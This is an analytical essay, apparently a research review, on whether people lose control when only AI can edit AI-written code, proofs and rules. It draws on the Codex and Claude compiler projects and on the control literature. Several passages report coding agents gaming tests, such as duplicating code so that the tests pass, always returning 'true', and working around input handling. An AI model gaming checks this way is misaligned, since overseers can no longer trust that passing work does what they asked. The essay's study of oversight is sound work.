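*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product for internal use with the company's Codex agent. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025 and barred people from writing any code, tests or documentation. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users. Three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but the team had no comparison project.

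The engineers didn't have to review pull requests, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. People kept control in other ways:

- They chose the priorities and turned users' feedback into conditions that a change had to meet.
- They set a fixed order of layers for the code, and automatic checks rejected any change that broke it.
- They recorded plans and design decisions in the repository, because Codex couldn't use anything that existed only in a chat or in someone's memory.

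Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop". The team later wrote down its principles as mechanical rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose small fixes. Lopopolo says the code doesn't always suit human taste but only has to be correct, maintainable and readable to future agents.

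This account is good evidence that a small team can use AI to steer a large codebase for five months. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody knows whether the design will stay coherent over years. OpenAI also sells Codex, and the account doesn't include how often changes failed or broke something.

### A compiler that became hard to extend

Anthropic's project had a much better specification. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language in early 2026. C has a detailed standard, large collections of tests and an established free compiler, GCC, that can settle most disputes. The copies wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler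 test suites.

Near the end, the agents' new features and bug fixes often broke existing functions. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests for each change, which helped the agents check their work. He still couldn't fully remove several of the compiler's limitations, despite trying hard, and judged that it had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. For example, the compiler can't produce small enough 16-bit code to start Linux on some processors. Its version took up over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.

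Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code as an outsider in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found a competent textbook design with impressive documentation. But several choices seemed designed to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite.

Later models may well be able to extend this compiler, but any project can grow beyond what its owners' model can handle. Someone then has to edit the code directly, wait for a better model or start again. Editing this compiler directly would mean learning 100,000 lines of code that no person wrote.

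### Reading the theorems and not the proofs

Formal proofs suit this division of work better, because Lean's kernel checks every step. Garg (2026) argues in *EconCSLib* that to trust a machine-written proof, a researcher needs to read only the definitions and theorems that come from the original paper. The project's agents have turned 20 papers in economics and computation, and parts of four others, into 986,391 lines of Lean. For each paper, they put the statements a person needs to read into one short file. A web page shows each original statement next to its Lean version, and a person can record whether the two match. Tau Ceti divides the work similarly, with people writing the plans and review rules.

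The argument is sound within its limits, but people haven't done most of the reading. Garg says they have used the web page only sparsely. AI does most of the checking. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares that translation with the paper. Both run in the same Codex system that wrote the code, so they may repeat its mistakes.

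People who read only the statements also have to check the definitions those statements use. A theorem may say that a function is convex, using a definition from elsewhere in the library. If that definition is wrong, the theorem means something other than what the reader thinks, and the kernel won't detect the error. Most researchers can't judge such definitions. Garg admits being unable to tell whether the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method of learning by trial, is exactly right.

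### An editor that makes only the requested change

Anyone who leaves the editing to AI also has to trust it not to change things it wasn't asked to change. The evidence suggests that coding agents do this less than the usual complaints imply. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) finds that agents' changes have 2.33 times as many lines as developers' changes for the same tasks, but most of the extra lines are tests. Outside the tests, the ratio is 1.09. On SWE-Bench Verified, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers did, and three left more.

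Even a change with no unneeded lines can alter behaviour that should have stayed the same. Carlini's agents did this often enough to stall the project, and Patel and colleagues found that unrequested differences in behaviour could go unnoticed until a later edit failed. Counting lines can't detect such differences, so somebody has to check the behaviour.

### A check that the same AI doesn't control

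A model that writes both a program and its tests may make the same mistake in both. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) finds that models catch significantly fewer faults when they write the tests after seeing faulty code than when they write them independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models shown buggy code write more tests that confirm the bug, and that reasoning models are more prone to this.

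Agents may also pass a check without doing what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to write a reusable library, but the tests ran only a demonstration of it. In one run, GPT wrote the library and then gave the demonstration a separate copy of the code. When the researchers disabled the library, all 29 tests still passed. Someone who later edited that library would see no change in the demonstration. In a run where Claude had connected the demonstration to the library, disabling the library made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

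A bad test can become a requirement. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a test that typed into a web page before the page was ready, so the text disappeared. The fault was in the test, but the agent worked around the page's normal handling of input to make the test pass.

McCarthy's team had similar problems, with agents sometimes passing narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team now often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where agents can't rewrite them to match the code, and tests its software against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs. A language model still judges many of the results, so the check is only partly independent.

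Carlini could test the agents' new compiler against GCC, an existing compiler. When the agents got stuck compiling Linux, a test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve one of the selected files. Few software projects can use this method, because it requires a program that already does the same job.

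### Access to a capable model

Editing through AI also depends on being able to pay for it. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room for improvement. Spending $1,000 a day comes to $220,000 per engineer over 220 working days. OpenAI's team doesn't report its costs.

Some projects depend on subsidised AI. Garg estimates that the first 13 papers in EconCSLib, plus about five still in progress, used about $16,000 worth of AI at list prices. A free subscription covered this, and Garg says the project fits an academic budget only because OpenAI subsidises use so heavily. If the subsidy ended, researchers could still read and cite the theorems, but changing them might cost far more.

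An older or cheaper model may not be a usable substitute. Carlini found that Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the Opus 4.6 model used in the experiment, could write a working compiler but not one that compiled large real projects. A team that lost access to Opus 4.6 and went back to Opus 4.5 might have had no model able to maintain what it had built.

None of these accounts describes an outage or the withdrawal of a model, so they don't show what the teams would have used instead. OpenAI's team arranged its repository mainly for Codex, but it keeps its rules in ordinary text files and automatic checks, which another company's model could probably use. A team could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier could withdraw it, and accept weaker results. OpenAI's engineers could edit the code without a model, but they would be making their first changes by hand, in a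 codebase of a million lines, while their usual tools were down.

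## Does human control weaken if only AI can change what AI has written?

Human control can weaken, but only if people lose more than the ability to edit by hand. People who can't edit an output themselves still have a good deal of control if they can check an AI's edits, replace the output or manage without it. They could gradually lose those options too, but none of the studies of AI-written code shows this happening, so the concern rests more on argument than on evidence.

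### The accumulation argument

Every output in the argument is fine when people accept it. The trouble comes later:

1. People accept an AI's output once it passes its checks.
2. They keep the outputs that work and build on them, so accepted outputs accumulate.
3. Circumstances and people's wishes change, so some of the outputs have to change.
4. Only AI can make those changes.
5. People therefore keep the formal authority to revise the outputs but lose the practical power to do so.

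The first four claims are empirical. Teams can accumulate AI output quickly, as OpenAI's did with a million lines of code in five months. Working outputs also need changes, as the existence of software maintenance shows.

The claim that only AI can make the changes has much less support. In public projects, people made more than four-fifths of the later commits to agents' code, though some of them probably used AI. Borg and colleagues found no significant slowdown when people edited AI-assisted code by hand. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) treats that result as a warning against blaming AI assistance itself, and suggests that the damage comes from teams that let AI replace disciplined engineering. Borg and colleagues' trial couldn't test that explanation because it compared code written with and without AI, not careful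 and careless ways of using AI.

The claim is closer to true for some other outputs. Engineers already retrain neural networks instead of editing them, and nobody is likely to revise the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by hand.

The conclusion depends on what counts as practical power. A shop owner who tells an AI to raise the remote surcharge, and then sees the right fees at the checkout, has not obviously lost any control. But if the AI misreads the request and nobody at the shop can tell, the owner's authority over the program gives them little control over what it does.

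### What is practical power?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the pace of AI development, separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists if someone could monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. People need the same four things to decide on edits to what AI has written. The shop owner has full authority to order a change, but may lack the information to decide whether to make it.

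Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, a stricter test than whether they have a nominal right to. An organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but not dare to because it has no alternative.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that people can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. By this definition, the shop owner is in control as long as the fees come out as intended, no matter who edits the program. This seems the most useful definition for outputs because it explains why direct editing matters when people have no other reliable way to get the changes they want.

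### A toy model

Invented numbers can show how accumulation might outrun people. This model is an illustration and not a forecast.

Suppose an organisation starts with nothing, and its AI adds 1,000 modules (separate pieces of a program) each year. Every year, a fifth of the existing modules need a change. A direct edit takes 10 hours, and the organisation has 4,000 hours of people's time a year, about two full-time jobs. The share of the changes that people can make is

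share = available hours / (modules × 1/5 × hours per edit)

with a maximum of 100%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Changes required that year | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share people can make at 10 hours per edit | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Share people can make at 20 hours per edit | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

People keep up until year 2 if each edit takes 10 hours, but only until year 1 if it takes 20. If the code were easier to edit and each change took 5 hours, they would keep up until year 4. Making code easier to edit therefore delays the point at which people fall behind, but they still reach it if the code keeps growing steadily. This team would also fall behind on code written by people if it grew as fast. AI matters in the model mostly because it makes such growth easy.

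Chin and colleagues would say the team lacks *requisite variety*, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's term for a system's having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. They point out that people can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it. One of their examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

The model leaves out several things that would help people:

- **AI help.** If AI makes each edit and a person spends one hour describing and checking it, people keep up until year 20. If the AI also adds modules twice as fast, that falls to year 10.
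- **Replacement.** People can delete modules instead of changing them. To stay at 2,000 modules while the AI adds 1,000 a year, they would have to retire half of the collection every year. That might suit temporary scripts, but not a bank's accounts.
- **Hiring.** Making all the changes by hand in year 10 would take 20,000 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. Many companies could afford that.
- **Priorities.** The model treats all changes as equally important. If people can pick the 400 that matter most out of 2,000, leaving the others undone may cost little.

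It also leaves out some possible problems. Edits may take longer as the collection grows and its modules come to depend on each other, and people who rarely edit may get slower at it.

### What the literature says about editing and dependence

Few writers discuss who edits AI outputs. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) does so most directly, separating two kinds of authority over a decision. Whatever makes the decision each time has *occupancy*, and whoever may change how it is made has *revision authority*.

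A neural network that chooses which data to remove from a full cache, thousands of times a second, has occupancy but no revision authority, because engineers install and retrain it. A coding agent that rewrites the removal rule once a month has revision authority, even though it never removes any data itself. Tan argues that autonomy consists of revision authority. On that view, a company could use no AI in its daily operations and still have given an AI a great deal of power.

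Tan would let an AI decide when a system's code needs rewriting and then rewrite it. People would keep control of the system's purpose, its objective and the rules it must never break. Every new version would have to pass verification, and the system would keep a verified fallback that doesn't use AI.

The scheme is harder to apply if the AI may also redesign the system. A new design needs new checks, because people wrote the old ones for the old design. Tan would therefore require checks that a person can still audit, so the design can't become too complicated for people to understand. Tan also assumes that AI-written code is as maintainable as human-written code, which the experiments haven't established.

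The other literature is mostly about dependence in general. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022), a law and technology scholar, says society takes on this kind of debt when people use answers that nobody can explain. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. Zittrain expects machine learning to create much more intellectual debt. He thinks it shifts control in a similar way to financial debt, which shifts control from the borrower to the lender and from the future to the past.

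In his discussion of understanding, Zittrain argues that people with a theory of why something works get a warning when the theory starts to fail. People without a theory may not realise that an output needs changing, even if changing it would be easy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly. If AI does the work, the second reason weakens, and people have less leverage when they vote or buy.

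Kulveit and colleagues come closest to the question of editing when they discuss law. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People would still be sovereign legally. In the extreme case, AI would write laws that suit machines, and citizens couldn't understand them without AI. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a possible future and don't measure how much of it has already happened.

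*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar loss of control in business and defence. Under "self-reinforcing dependence", AI-managed operations set a pace that people can match only by using more AI. "Irreversible entanglement" follows when people would lose their livelihoods if the AI were switched off and no longer have the skills to take over. Both ideas concern running systems rather than revising them, although an organisation that can't pause a system will also find that system hard to rebuild.

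Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern the AI itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company could keep that ability and still be unable to change the million lines of code its model had written, which would keep running after the model was shut down.

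Even if the accumulation argument is right, it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way to restore their influence, which would need separate evidence.

### Don't we already rely on systems that few people can change?

Banks still process trillions of dollars with programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. Few people can modify these programs, yet banks haven't lost control of their customers' accounts. A sceptic could reasonably ask why AI-written software would be any worse.

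Hard-to-edit systems already weaken human control to some extent, and banks have paid heavily for control over their software. Zittrain notes that consulting firms have charged banks such as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia hundreds of millions of dollars to replace their old systems. In 2012, a routine software patch at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments, and the trouble lasted for days.

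Having a few people who can edit a system is also very different from having none. A bank can hire a retired COBOL programmer or train a new one, and two programmers are unlikely to share a blind spot. If only AI could make the changes, and most organisations used one of a few models, one fault or one supplier's decision could affect them all at once.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that institutions have always needed people to carry out their decisions, and people can object or refuse. A programmer told to add an illegal charge to customers' accounts might resign or talk to a journalist. An AI might also refuse, but that would depend on how its developer had trained it.

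The history of COBOL therefore suggests that societies can cope with a shortage of people who can edit code, as long as some people still have the skill.

### Can people replace what they can't edit?

Replacement works well when an output does a small, clear job. Engineers who disliked Google's scheduling formula, for example, could replace it without understanding it or changing the rest of the system.

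A payment system that fifty other programs rely on is much harder to replace. The new system has to preserve everything those programs depend on, including behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as a safeguard against charging a customer twice. So replacement also gets harder as AI-written work accumulates, because later work builds on earlier work.

If only AI can replace what AI has written, people can discard a given output but still depend on AI. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) calls this *software production lock-in*. An organisation that uses AI agents can be tied to the models and tools that produce its software, as well as to a particular software platform or the company that runs its servers. The paper recommends that organisations keep the ability to switch models, agent tools, interfaces and evaluation procedures, without requiring them to do everything themselves.

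The evaluation procedures may be the most valuable item on that list, because an organisation with its own tests can have another supplier's model write a replacement and check whether it works. If it relied on its current supplier's model to judge the replacement, it would have no independent way to compare the two versions.

### Would a trustworthy AI editor be enough?

If an AI always did what people asked, told them honestly what it changed and was always available, people would have more control over most outputs than they do now. Small shop owners, for example, have always been free to change their shop's software, but few of them can program.

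*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) discusses Maffulli's version of this argument. Open-source licences give everyone the legal right to modify a program, but only people with the necessary skills can exercise that right. AI coding assistants let many more people do so. The paper accepts that this is happening, at least at the margin. If AI editors were trustworthy, insisting that people edit by hand would mostly protect programmers' influence.

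Even then, people would have to notice that something needs changing and know what to ask for, which is difficult if nobody understands the current rules. Many small requests can also add up to a result that nobody wanted. For example, a council's housing office might have an AI require proof of a school place from new tenants, while the education office has it require proof of an address from new pupils. Each office gets what it asked for, but families who move to the area can get neither a home nor a school place.

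Kulveit and colleagues say this kind of drift can happen on a much larger scale, with society moving away from what people want even while each AI meets its own goals. A good AI would probably warn the council if it saw both sets of rules, but somebody would still have to show it both and have the power to overrule one of the offices.

People also have to trust the company that supplies the AI. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* warns that a supplier can change or withdraw the model, block certain modifications, record customers' code or insert behaviour that customers can't audit. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative, so one group can gain it while another loses it. An AI that follows its supplier's wishes perfectly could still leave the customer with less control than before.

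### What if the AI's aims are in doubt?

If people can't be sure that an AI is trying to do what they asked, they have to consider that it may have added something else to an edit. What protects them is a check that the AI can't influence, and some outputs have much better checks than others:

| Output | What an independent check can confirm after an AI's edit | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
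| Formal proof | The proof establishes the stated theorem | Whether the statement and its definitions mean what they should |
| Access rules in Cedar | Which requests the old and new rules treat differently | Whether those differences are intended |
| Ordinary program | The program gives the right results in the cases tested | Everything the tests leave out |
| Regulation | Very little | Almost everything |

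An untrusted AI can safely repair the proof of a theorem whose statement people have read and understood. Letting the same AI rewrite a payment program is much riskier, because the program could pass every test and still behave differently on a date nobody tested.

A second AI can review the first one's work, but this helps less if the two share the same training or supplier. Kulveit and colleagues note that human review of AI decisions may itself come to depend on more AI. Publishing a model's weights and training code also helps only partly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, users still couldn't rule out tampering with the training data. They could verify only that the published materials produce the model.

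A person may also have the bad aims. Tan warns that an agent with permission to rewrite and deploy code is a target for attackers. They could design a workload that steers what the agent writes, or take over the agent and use its permissions.

People tend to check less carefully when an editor keeps getting things right. Tan points to driving automation, where the most dangerous systems have been good enough for drivers to trust but not good enough to handle their own failures. Software teams may be starting to check less too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as AI use grew.

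Direct editing is a limited defence against an untrustworthy AI. In year 10 of the toy model, the team can edit only 400 of its 10,000 modules, so it has little chance of finding a flaw deliberately hidden somewhere in the code. Direct editing is more useful for building and maintaining a few things that the AI never touches, such as the checks on its work.

### What would people give up by insisting on direct editing?

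An organisation that insisted on making every change by hand would give up a lot. In the toy model, it would have to stop at 2,000 modules, and by year 10 it would have 8,000 fewer than its competitors could have.

Competition makes such restraint hard to sustain. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give AI more freedom. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, says that pressure to be productive leads teams to delegate more and more to AI and makes this hard to reverse. It recommends that teams record every task they delegate to AI and make it easy to return a task to a person without embarrassment.

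Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. These accounts depict societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, but people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The Rust project's limit on AI-written changes is a small example of such resistance.

Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat the loss of control as inevitable. But people can resist that loss only if they notice it, and with a large collection of working programs they see few signs of it until they want something changed. Rust's maintainers had an unusually clear signal because they were reviewing the code themselves.

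An organisation can keep its most critical modules directly editable by people and let AI change the rest. Suppose the one in the toy model decides that 1,000 of its 10,000 modules are critical. Keeping those directly editable means people make 200 changes a year, which takes 2,000 hours, half of the organisation's human time. AI can make the other 1,800 changes, and people have the remaining 2,000 hours to check them, a little over an hour each. The organisation gets all 10,000 modules and keeps direct control of the critical ones. But it has to know which modules are critical, and their number has to grow more slowly than the rest.

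### Which outputs most need a human fallback?

A human fallback is something people can run and change without AI, such as an older program, a short set of rules or a paper procedure. In Tan's scheme, a system switches to its fallback if the AI's version fails, so the result is no worse than the fallback would have delivered. This works only if the switch is quick and reversible, and if the failed version has not corrupted the data. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a fallback must not depend on the same infrastructure as the system it replaces.

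Fallbacks need editing too. If the shop adds a fourth delivery zone and nobody updates the printed price list behind the counter, the list won't help when the program breaks. Because each fallback needs upkeep, people can maintain only a limited number and have to choose which ones to keep.

People should above all be able to edit the software that limits and monitors AI. This software sets what an agent may access, records what it did, runs tests it can't alter and can shut it down. If people come to doubt an AI, they can't rely on it to change its own limits. These programs can often be short enough for people to edit directly.

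Some systems, such as payments, hospital equipment and power supplies, can do serious harm within hours when they go wrong. People won't have time to wait for a supplier to restore a model or for another AI to write a replacement, so these systems need a fallback, which can be much simpler than the system it stands in for. A hospital that can admit patients and record their medicines on paper can keep going while somebody repairs the software.

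Laws and public rules need a different fallback. A bad regulation usually causes harm slowly, but it binds people who never agreed to use it, and no machine can check whether it is what the public wants. Officials need to be able to explain and amend the text themselves, and citizens need to understand it well enough to object. Lawmakers can temporarily return to the previous version of the law if they have kept it workable.

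Zittrain's example of a harmless use of machine learning is a pizza recipe. Nobody needs to know why the toppings go well together, and anyone who dislikes the pizza can make another. Most temporary scripts are like this. To distinguish such cases from dangerous ones, Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on answers it can't explain. An organisation could keep a similar list of outputs that none of its staff can edit.

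Most mathematical proofs also need little protection. If nobody ever edits Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem again, the theorem will still be true and mathematicians can still cite it. But a proof about software in use may need repair whenever the code changes. If only AI could repair the proof that seL4's code meets its specification, people could still change the code, but without AI they would not know whether the new version met the specification.
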